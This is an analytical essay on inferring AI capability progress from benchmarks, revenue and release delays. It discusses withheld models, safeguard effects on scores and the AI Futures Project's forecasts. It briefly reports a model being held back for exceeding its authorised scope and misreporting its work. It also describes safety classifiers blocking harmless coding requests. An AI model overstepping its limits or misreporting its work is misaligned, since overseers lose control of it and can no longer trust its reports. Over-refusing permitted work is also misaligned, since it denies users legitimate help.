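New capacity may soon make it clearer how much the shortage matters. Anthropic is renting chips from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, for about $3.1 billion a month, and expects to have all of them by December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter, though that bill may already include some of these chips. If revenue jumps early in 2027 without a new model or a price cut, the shortage was probably holding it back. If revenue hardly changes, either customers did not want much more or Anthropic used the chips for research.

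The test could also be delayed. Anthropic warns in its filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if they lose it, contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all (Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*).

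## Restricted and unreleased models

New chips are not the only thing that can change an AI company's sales while its models stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch and restored it almost three weeks later. AI companies have also released models late, sold them with some functions blocked, and kept them in-house. All of this widens or narrows the gap between the released frontier and the internal frontier, but the effect on the evidence depends on what the company did:

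| What the company did | Example | Benchmark scores | Usage and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the model internal | GPT-6.1 Astra | no outside scores, so progress looks slower until a successor comes out | none |
| Delayed the release | Claude Mythos Preview | on time if outsiders get early access, otherwise late | late |
| Blocked some functions | GPT-6 Astra | depend on which version the tester has | too low in the blocked field |
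| Suspended the model | Claude Fable 5 | unchanged | fall and recover with no change in ability |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scores 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. Some of that gain may have existed inside OpenAI since September, but outsiders saw it all at once in November. If successors keep the gains of withheld models, the best released models eventually catch up with the withheld ones.

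The benchmark evidence on Claude Mythos Preview came about three months before the public could buy anything similar. METR tested the model in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed Mythos in April and kept models of that class from the public, partly because it considered their cyber skills too dangerous, until it released one, Fable 5, in June.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results for the version with special access, not the default one. These results measure the model's ability better than default-version results would, but they are less informative about what most customers get. Testing the default version could make a stronger model look weaker, because it may refuse more questions. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If both refused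 benchmark questions at those rates, an Astra that could solve every question would score 8.5%, and a Sol that could solve half of them would score 20.5%. Refusal rates on a real benchmark would be different, but the weaker model could still rank higher.

OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may also stop legitimate tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. When a developer's software is calling the model through the API, the task simply ends. A tester running a long benchmark this way might record the interruption as a failure by the model.

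When one company withholds a model, competition limits how far the released frontier falls behind the best existing model. During the Fable suspension, customers could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which was only about three weeks of progress behind Fable on the ECI. The gap would be much larger if several leading companies delayed their releases together.

### The arithmetic of a changing delay

Let *I*(*t*) be the internal frontier at time *t* and *L*(*t*) the delay before customers get the same capability. The released frontier is then

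*R*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*(*t*))

If the internal frontier rises steadily by *r* points a year,

yearly growth of the released frontier = *r* × (1 − yearly change in the delay)

with the delay measured in years. A constant delay drops out. Suppose the internal frontier rises from 160 to 174 over a year, close to the ECI's recent pace:

| | Delay grows from 2 to 5 months | Delay stays at 2 months | Delay shrinks from 5 to 2 months |
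|---|---|---|---|
| Released frontier, start of year | 157.7 | 157.7 | 154.2 |
| Released frontier, end of year | 168.2 | 171.7 | 171.7 |
| Gain that customers see | 10.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

In the first column, the delay grows by a quarter of a year, so progress seems 25% slower than it is. In the last column, progress seems 25% faster than it is. A time horizon that really doubles every 4 months would seem to double every 5.3 months in the first case and every 3.2 months in the last.

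The error is smaller over a longer period, unless the delay keeps changing in the same direction. If the released frontier gained 28 points over two years while the delay grew by three months in total, the internal frontier rose 16 points a year. If the delay instead shrank by three months, the internal frontier rose 12.4 points a year. Both rates are more than twice the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models.

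Shrinking release delays may have contributed to the apparent acceleration, but they can't explain most of it. If companies' best internal models had improved by only 6 points a year since late 2024, the delay would have had to shrink by 16 months every year for released models to improve by 14 points a year. Over two years, the delay would have shrunk by 32 months, so companies would have needed internal models in 2024 that were nearly three years ahead of their products.

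Over a single year, even the choice of end date can change the measured trend. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of models under special safety terms, shows that the company designated Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps are 83 and 70 days, or about 3 points of progress each. A one-year trend for a single company that starts just after a release and ends just before one would miss about a fifth of the year's gain. Measuring from release to release avoids this error.

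### Dating models by their first test

One correction is to plot each model at the date of its first known evaluation instead of its release date. This puts Mythos Preview in March. An analyst who waited for a public model of the same class would date the advance to June, three months late, which is an error of 3.5 points at a rate of 14 points a year.

The analyst has to apply the same dating rule to every model. Suppose one model came out a year after another and scored 14 points higher, and outsiders tested only the newer one before release, three months early. Dating the older model by release and the newer one by evaluation shortens the gap to nine months and raises the growth rate from 14 to 18.7 points a year. Mixing the rules could therefore produce an apparent acceleration without any new scores. This is a real risk because early access for outside testers has become more common,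 while the records for older models often start at release.

The date of a model's first test also shows only that the model existed by then. The company may already have had it for months, and may have improved it between the test and the release. If the score comes from the released version, pairing it with the test date makes progress look slightly too early.

### The released frontier as a lower bound

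A company can use any model it sells, so its best internal model is at least as capable as its best released one. Statisticians call this kind of data censored and have standard methods for analyzing it. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year medical study ends, the researchers record a survival time of at least five years, rather than recording exactly five years or excluding the patient.

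To apply the idea here, assume that the internal frontier follows a straight line *μ*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* with random scatter *σ*. Some internal scores become known, for example when a company publishes dated tests of a model. On other dates the analyst has only the released score *R*. The two kinds of observation enter the calculation differently:

known internal score *C*: *φ*((*C* − *μ*(*t*))/*σ*)/*σ*

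lower bound *R*: 1 − Φ((*R* − *μ*(*t*))/*σ*)

Here *φ* is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. The second expression is the probability that the internal frontier lies above the released score. The analyst multiplies the terms for all the dates and chooses the line that makes the product largest.

Suppose the fitted line predicts an internal frontier score of 170, with a standard deviation of 3. A released score of 164 then has a 98% chance of being below the actual internal frontier, so it hardly affects the fit. A released score of 173 has only a 16% chance of being below it, so it pulls the line up. An ordinary regression would treat the 164 as a measurement of the internal frontier, which would pull the line down.

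Lower bounds alone can't determine the slope, since any line that is high enough satisfies them all, so the analyst needs at least a few known internal scores. METR has the same problem with horizons of "at least 16 hours". The usual method for censored data also assumes that whether a score is censored doesn't depend on its value. Companies violate that assumption when they hold a model back partly because it is so capable, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the missing scores are probably higher than the method would predict.

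The release delay can set an upper limit on the internal frontier. If customers always get a capability within six months, the internal frontier in January can't be above the released frontier in July. If the released frontier rises 14 points a year, this confines the January value to a range of about 7 points, but analysts can't apply the limit until July. Estimates of the internal frontier are therefore always weakest for the most recent months, and analysts should expect to revise them.

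### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model in two forms, and comparing them comes close to measuring the effect of restrictions directly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. *Covered Models* also lists a Fable and a Mythos for versions 5.1 and 5.2.

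When Fable's safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange, block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. On a benchmark, the effect of the safeguards is then

Mythos score − Fable score = *b* × (*m* − *f*)

where *b* is the share of questions that the classifiers block, *m* is Mythos's success rate on those questions, and *f* is the older model's success rate on them. Suppose the classifiers block 10% of a programming test, and Mythos would solve 70% of the blocked questions and Opus 4.8 would solve 40%. Fable scores 3 percentage points lower than Mythos. If the testing software counts a block as a failure, the gap is 7 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a score near 60%, those gaps would lower the model's estimated ECI by about 1.3 and 2.9 points, or between one and two and a half months of progress.

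Programming tests are likely to show a larger gap than tests of literature or law. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifier it added before restoring the model flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

Safeguards also change between versions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of them after customers complained about refusals. If Fable's score rose from 66% to 70% between two versions while Mythos's rose from 70% to 72%, half of Fable's gain would have come from looser safeguards. An analyst would therefore use the Mythos scores to track capability and the Fable scores to track what the public can buy.

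The main obstacle is that only Anthropic and its approved partners can test Mythos, so everyone else depends on the scores they choose to publish. Mythos also has some safeguards of its own, so comparing it with Fable shows only the effect of Fable's extra safeguards, which is smaller than the effect of all Fable's safeguards combined.

### What the Fable suspension can show about revenue

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because the US government had applied export controls to it and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. The model came back on 1 July, after 18 full days. The suspension resembles an experiment because the government chose the timing. Demand had not weakened beforehand, and no rival's model launch had prompted it.

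The company's loss per day would be

loss = *F* × (1 − *k* × *p*)

where *F* is what Fable would have earned that day, *k* is the share of its work that customers move to Anthropic's other models, and *p* is the price of that work relative to Fable. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* gives Fable's price per token as twice that of Opus 4.8. If customers moved everything to Opus 4.8 and used the same number of tokens, *p* would be ½ and Anthropic would lose half of Fable's revenue. The loss measures how much better Fable was than the customers' next choice, and says little about the value of AI in general.

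Suppose Fable would have earned $30 million a day, a figure invented for illustration. Losing half of that for 18 days comes to $270 million, or 2.3% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Without the loss, revenue would have grown by 150% that quarter instead of 144%. Nobody could predict the quarter's growth accurately enough to detect that difference in the published accounts.

Almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, so any lost sales made third-quarter growth look higher by comparison. In the example calculation, growth would have been 43% without the suspension, compared with the 47% Anthropic reported. The suspension could have caused the third-quarter slowdown only if customers stayed away after the model returned. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports the prospectus's warning that such restrictions could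 seriously harm the company's reputation, but this warning is not evidence that the company lost sales.

Even Anthropic's own daily records would need careful interpretation. Customers had used Fable for only three days before the suspension, so there is almost no normal period for comparison. Subscribers were due to get the model at no extra cost until 22 June, so many of them would have paid nothing extra during more than half of the suspension anyway. After the model returned, subscriptions included a limited amount of Fable use until 7 July, after which subscribers had to buy credits. A rise in revenue in the second week of July could come from that change alone.

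Anthropic's compute shortage makes the loss smaller still, because chips that would have run Fable could serve people who were waiting for other models. The fall in revenue would then reflect only how much more Fable earns per chip than Anthropic's other models.

Mythos 5 might offer a better comparison because its customers did not all get it back at once. The US government approved its return for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic was still working to extend access to other partners at the end of the month. Anthropic could compare spending by the two groups during the gap. Because the approved organisations weren't a random sample, Anthropic would have to check that the two groups' spending had moved together before June.

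FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) says that the suspension barely changed its central forecast of an IPO in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. The forecast is an opinion about investors and does not measure customer demand.

### Terms that keep customers away

Fable's data-retention terms restricted its sales, although the model itself was not restricted. Anthropic keeps customers' requests and the model's answers for at least 30 days because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. A bank or hospital with such an agreement might consider Fable the best model available but be unable to use it for sensitive work.

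Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the terms in its prospectus. They may have reduced revenue, but nobody has published a figure for any loss. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses complained the policy made it hard to use the company's best models with sensitive information. These complaints show that some customers wanted more than they could buy, but they don't measure how much more.

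Anthropic has since loosened the policy. As of late November, the 30-day rule is still the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use all three Fable models for internal work without it. From this autumn Anthropic is also phasing in a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Some of Anthropic's revenue growth in October could therefore come from customers who had wanted Fable since June. Anthropic could check by comparing customers that had zero-retention agreements with similar customers that did not. If only the first group's spending jumped when the exception began, the old terms had probably been limiting it. This would be an unusually clear example of revenue changing for reasons unrelated to capability, because benchmark scores would stay the same.

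### Measurements from inside the companies

An AI company can measure its most capable internal models directly. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index can reflect models that nobody outside the company has used, and it doesn't depend on prices or how fast customers adopt new products.

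The share also depends on adoption within Anthropic. Staff may give Claude more responsibility because they have learned to trust it or because managers encourage them to, even if the model is no better. The ECI's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. For that to raise a success rate from 1% to 26%, the slope would have to be about 0.5, more than twice that of ARC-AGI, which is already a steep benchmark. Either a small improvement in capability makes an unusually large difference to whether Claude can lead a project, or something besides capability raised the share.

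A change in the mix of work can also raise Claude's share. Suppose people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then takes on 34 extra projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share rises to 26%, even though people still lead 99. Whether this has affected Anthropic's index depends on how the index weights large and small projects.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A consistent bias would affect the level of the index more than its trend, but ratings that became more generous over the six months would produce a false rise. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the work from February and August without knowing the dates.

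Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express's report on the amended prospectus. Even a much better model could raise that share by only a few more points, and the studies of software output have shown that the volume of code is a poor measure of finished work.

OpenAI's results on its own research tasks point the other way. Ramez Naam reads them as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Giving successive models the same tasks tracks a trend better than measuring a share of work that keeps changing. However, the results could also be flat because the tasks include steps that no current model can manage, which would hide progress on the other steps. The two companies' figures can both be right, because Claude could lead many more routine projects while OpenAI's models make no progress on difficult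 ones. Together, the figures are too weak to establish whether the best internal models are pulling further ahead of the best released ones.

Safety ratings are cruder but sometimes arrive earlier. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. It confirmed that level for GPT-6.2 Astra in September. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Such ratings show that a model has passed a threshold but not by how much, so they don't give a rate of progress.

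Independent measurement inside the companies would be more useful than any of these. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company. If these evaluators gave every new internal model the same private tests and published the dates and scores, outsiders would have the internal scores that the censoring method needs.

### Pauses in release and pauses in training

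Delaying a finished model hides progress, whereas stopping training prevents some of it. The two can look alike at first. Suppose the internal frontier normally rises 14 points a year and customers get each advance three months later. In one case, a company releases nothing in April and May and gets back to its usual three-month delay by the end of September. In the other, it stops all training in April and May and then continues at its old pace. The released frontier gains:

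| Quarter | Releases stop for two months | Training stops for two months |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| April to June | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| July to September | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| October to December | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Whole year | 14.0 | 11.7 |

If only releases pause, the next models jump back to the old trend. A two-month pause in training instead leaves progress two months behind that trend, even after it resumes at the old rate. An analyst who looked only at the slow quarter couldn't tell which had happened.

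The training pauses of 2026 were partial. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in the summer, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It paused larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. It later paused training for its most capable systems again, and Bloomberg reported on 17 November that it had only recently resumed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

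At the ECI's current pace, stopping all progress for two weeks would set the index back about half a point, and stopping it for a month would set it back 1.2 points. Both amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so nobody could detect pauses this short in benchmark data. Partial pauses would slow progress less, because researchers can keep planning, testing and working on smaller models.

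Revenue could rise during a training pause if the company uses the idle chips to serve waiting customers. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A new base model needs further training and safety tests before anyone can buy it, so Anthropic's late start will affect customers and its accounts well after the pause.

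## Models that infer capability from revenue

Some forecasters use revenue to predict when AI will reach a particular ability, even though revenue also depends on capacity, safeguards and accounting rules. The most explicit attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group tries to predict when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

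### Ten times the revenue for every 15 points

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, treat the run rate of the leading AI developer as an exponential function of the ECI. Up to August 2026, they found, revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

revenue = *R*₀ × 10^((ECI − *E*₀)/15)

where *R*₀ and *E*₀ are today's revenue and today's score. A gain of 5 points should multiply revenue by about 2.2. To get a date, the forecasters guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. They work out which ECI score matches that revenue, and then when the index should reach that score.

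If the index keeps rising at the same pace, it drops out of the calculation, and the formula extends the revenue trend. The index affects the forecast when its pace changes. For example, if a shortage of data centres slowed AI progress, the formula would forecast slower revenue growth, which a plain trend line would not.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the formula leaves out the share of compute that a company uses to serve customers and the margin it earns on them. Even if both stayed fixed, revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI. They allow for these omissions by judgement. Anthropic's run rate had grown 10x a year for several years, but they expected it to slow soon and chose 5x to 7x as the current rate. At their figure of 15 ECI points a year, revenue rises tenfold for every 18 to 21 points, so their forecast assumes that revenue grows less per ECI point than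 it did in their data.

The guess about revenue can matter even more than the growth rate. The table below starts from Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and uses invented revenue levels.

| Revenue when coding is automated | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 7x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| $1 trillion | 20 months | 17 months | 14 months |
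| $3 trillion | 29 months | 24 months | 20 months |

No company has yet had an Automated Coder, so there is no past case that would help a forecaster choose the row.

### Testing the formula

At 14 ECI points a year, the formula predicts revenue growth of 10^(14/15), or about 8.6x a year. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly than that. Dividing 14 by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth gives the number of ECI points that went with each tenfold rise in revenue:

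| Run rate | Growth per year | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies, 2025 | 4.7x | 21 |
| Both companies, January to August 2026 | 7.5x | 16 |
| Larger company at each date, January to July 2026 | 6.9x | 17 |
| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | about 30x | about 10 |
| OpenAI, January to August 2026 | about 3x | about 30 |

The choice of company matters more than the choice of year. The AI Futures Project follows the leading developer, which was OpenAI at the start of 2026 and Anthropic by the summer. Customers moving between the two companies barely affect their combined figure, and on that figure 15 points is slightly too few for 2026 and clearly too few for 2025.

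One can also use the formula in reverse to estimate capability from revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, which would mean a gain of 5.8 ECI points, and 47% in the third, which would mean 2.5 points. The index itself rises about 3.5 points a quarter. Over the six quarters since early 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew about 45-fold, equivalent to 25 points, compared with about 21 on the index. The quarterly errors partly cancel over this longer period, but this is a weak test because the forecasters chose the 15-point ratio after seeing most of that revenue.

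Revenue since August is a fairer test, though it covers only three months. If Anthropic's run rate had grown 5x to 7x a year from the end of July, it would have reached between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October, but the company reported about $81 billion.

### Why the ratio moves

The change from 21 points to 16 may not need much explanation. The calculation assumes that the index rose exactly 14 points in each year, but a single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. If the ECI frontier had been rising at 18 points a year in 2026, the ratio would have been 21 in both years.

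If the change is real, it could be because customers start paying only once a model is capable enough for their needs. Suppose one group of customers would spend a total of $5 billion a year on a model that scores at least 150, and another group would spend $50 billion a year on one that scores at least 155. Improving from 149 to 151 would then add $5 billion in annual revenue, while the same two-point gain from 154 to 156 would add $50 billion. Revenue would grow in bursts while the index rose steadily, as may have happened when coding agents became widely useful. An exponential formula fitted during a burst will overestimate later revenue.

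If sales could grow only as fast as the world's capacity for agentic work, the ratio would not measure how much customers value a better model. With capacity growing 4.6x a year and the index rising a steady 14 points a year, the ratio would be 21. If AI progress then became twice as fast while capacity kept growing at the same rate, the ratio would be 42. But growth in capacity alone can't explain 2026, when revenue grew faster than 4.6x a year.

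### Progress or diffusion

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. A company can train a model on questions like those in a test, but it would struggle to persuade thousands of businesses to keep paying for a model that didn't help them. Revenue also has no maximum score, and it covers the untidy work that test designers tend to leave out. You and Bye are more cautious, because revenue can grow through wider adoption as well as through better models.

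Both can be right, since a number that is hard to fake can still have more than one cause. If *g* is the yearly gain in ECI points, *h* is the number of points needed for better models to raise revenue tenfold, and *d* is the yearly growth that diffusion would cause by itself, then

log₁₀(revenue growth) = *g*/*h* + log₁₀(*d*)

This is the same problem as separating compute from algorithms. With growth of 4.7x and a gain of 14 points, as in 2025, many pairs of *h* and *d* fit perfectly, but they give very different forecasts:

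| Growth from diffusion (*d*) | Points per tenfold rise from better models (*h*) | Revenue growth if models stop improving | Revenue growth if AI progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | none | 22x |
| 2x | 38 | 2x | 11x |
| 4x | 200 | 4x | 5.5x |

If the second row were true and models stopped improving, anyone using the AI Futures formula in reverse would conclude that the ECI had risen 4.5 points that year.

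The first row is very unlikely, because some firms are always adopting tools that others already use. The number of firms adopting AI can't explain most of the growth either. In the Census survey, the share of firms using AI rose 1.4x in about eleven months, from 17.3% to 24.6%, and some of those firms probably adopted it because the models had improved. The main disagreement is about why firms that already use AI are using more of it. The model may have become good enough for more of their teams, or the first team may have taken a year to convince the others.

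### Time horizons

The AI Futures Project has two other ways of predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its original method extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length the forecasters consider sufficient.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

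The group now says this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and their forecast dates depend heavily on the answer.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds an objection based on company data. Forecasts that extend METR's trend using ECI scores give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI measures on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, the horizon on real work would lag the extrapolation by about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but one this large makes it risky to treat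 a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do inside a company.

### Coding speed-up

The forecasters prefer the third method, which follows how much AI speeds up the engineers at an AI company. Let *u* be the speed-up, so that *u* = 2 means engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *T* months. The time until the speed-up reaches a target *u*\* is then

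months = *T* × log₂((*u*\* − 1)/(*u*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up *u*₀ of 2, a doubling time *T* of 5 months and a target of 20. With these values, the speed-up would reach the target in 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, in May 2028. Raising the target to 32, as in the group's full model, would add only about four months. The date depends more on the present speed-up. A trial by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x would push the date back by almost a year.

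The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, 30 of Claude Code's heaviest users reported a median speed-up of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported 4x. So *u* − 1 rose 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, a doubling time of about two months.

The two surveys are hard to compare because the 4x is a geometric mean and the 1.25x is a median. Suppose five engineers report speed-ups of 1, 1, 1.25, 4 and 20. Their median is 1.25, but their geometric mean is 2.5. Switching from the median to the geometric mean would look like a sixfold rise in *u* − 1 even if all five gave the same answers both times. Choosing heavy users for the first survey probably made the starting figure too high for staff in general, which would understate the rise.

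The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff affects the doubling time only if it grows. That is true if people overstate *u* − 1 by a constant factor, but other errors don't fully cancel. Because the method subtracts one, small errors in the first survey have a large effect. If the true starting figure were 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two, and if it were 1.1x, the doubling time would be 1.4 months.

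The group also corrected for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. It dated the 4x to when the trend would have reached a model that good, which spreads the rise over about a year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the real figure was longer. The correction makes sense if Mythos was a temporary leap, but if it was an early sign of faster progress, the correction removed some of the acceleration the forecasters were trying to detect.

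### Agreement among the three methods

All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method needs a threshold (a level of revenue, a time horizon or a speed-up) that nobody has observed, and the same person chose all three. Someone who already expects automated coding around 2028 may find the thresholds that lead to 2028 the most natural, even without calculating the date each one gives. The group says its members may have been subconsciously biased in this way. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before setting his own values for that method.

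The methods also share the same projection of AI progress. If it is too slow, all three dates will be too late. For three estimates that each have a typical error *σ*, and errors with correlation *ρ*, the average has an error of

*σ* × √((1 + 2*ρ*)/3)

If each date is uncertain by 12 months, averaging three independent estimates would reduce the error to about 7 months. If the estimates' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the error of the average would still be almost 11 months. Agreement between the methods would be more informative if a different person set the inputs for each one without seeing the others' answers.

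### The November revision

Within three months the group had changed its forecast substantially, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

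*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from this that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7x what it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November.

The November forecast concerns a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been around 2030, as thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports. The new post uses several methods:

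| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
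| Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The list does not include revenue or the time horizon as a separate method. The last method keeps the old model but discards every simulated future in which AI had not sped up progress by 1.7x by November 2026. Very few of the original simulations passed that test, so the February date depends on a small set of unusual cases. The method also assumes that 1.7x is correct, although METR's range is wide. If the true figure were 1.3x, the filter would have kept the wrong futures. The predicted date is later if the simulations must also match an estimate of 1.2x for May 2026.

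METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR is right, the group's earlier forecast was clearly too confident, but that doesn't make the new one reliable. thezvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

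Revenue growth in the same months implied slower progress. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between July and October, which the 15-point formula converts to a gain of only 1.4 ECI points. In November, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

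The two findings need not conflict, because METR studied progress inside Anthropic, while customers pay for released models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Sales could also have slowed because capacity was short or the first rush to adopt coding agents had ended, even as the released models kept improving.

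### A joint model

Instead of converting revenue directly into capability, an analyst could estimate capability from benchmarks, prices, usage and revenue together. The model would treat the capability of the internal frontier, *I*, as a hidden quantity. The AI Futures Project provides one link, since it assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points:

internal frontier: *I* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(effective compute)

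The other equations describe what outsiders can see:

released frontier: *C*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*)

benchmarks: score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))) + error

price: *P* = serving cost × markup

adoption: d*N*/d*t* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*M*)

usage: *Q* = min{ *N* × *B* × 10^(*βC*) × *P*^(−*ε*), *S* }

revenue: *R* = *P* × *Q*

As before, *L* is the release delay, *N* is the number of adopters, *M* is the maximum number of adopters, *ε* is the price elasticity and *S* is serving capacity. *B* sets the basic level of use, and *β* sets how strongly better models increase it. The AI Futures formula is a special case in which the price and number of adopters are constant, capacity is ample and *β* = 1/15. In a fuller version, *M* would rise with *C*, because better models are useful to more firms.

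Public data can settle some of these quantities much better than others:

| Quantity | What public data provide | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark slopes and difficulties (*α*, *D*) | good estimates from many shared tests | that one number can describe a model |
| Price (*P*) | list prices | discounts and the real price of subscriptions |
| Markup | an average for Anthropic | markups at other companies and on each model |
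| Adopters and speed of adoption (*N*, *r*) | frequent Census surveys | how deeply each firm uses AI |
| Ceiling on adoption (*M*) | almost nothing | nearly all of it |
| Price elasticity (*ε*) | estimates from one marketplace | that large firms respond in the same way |
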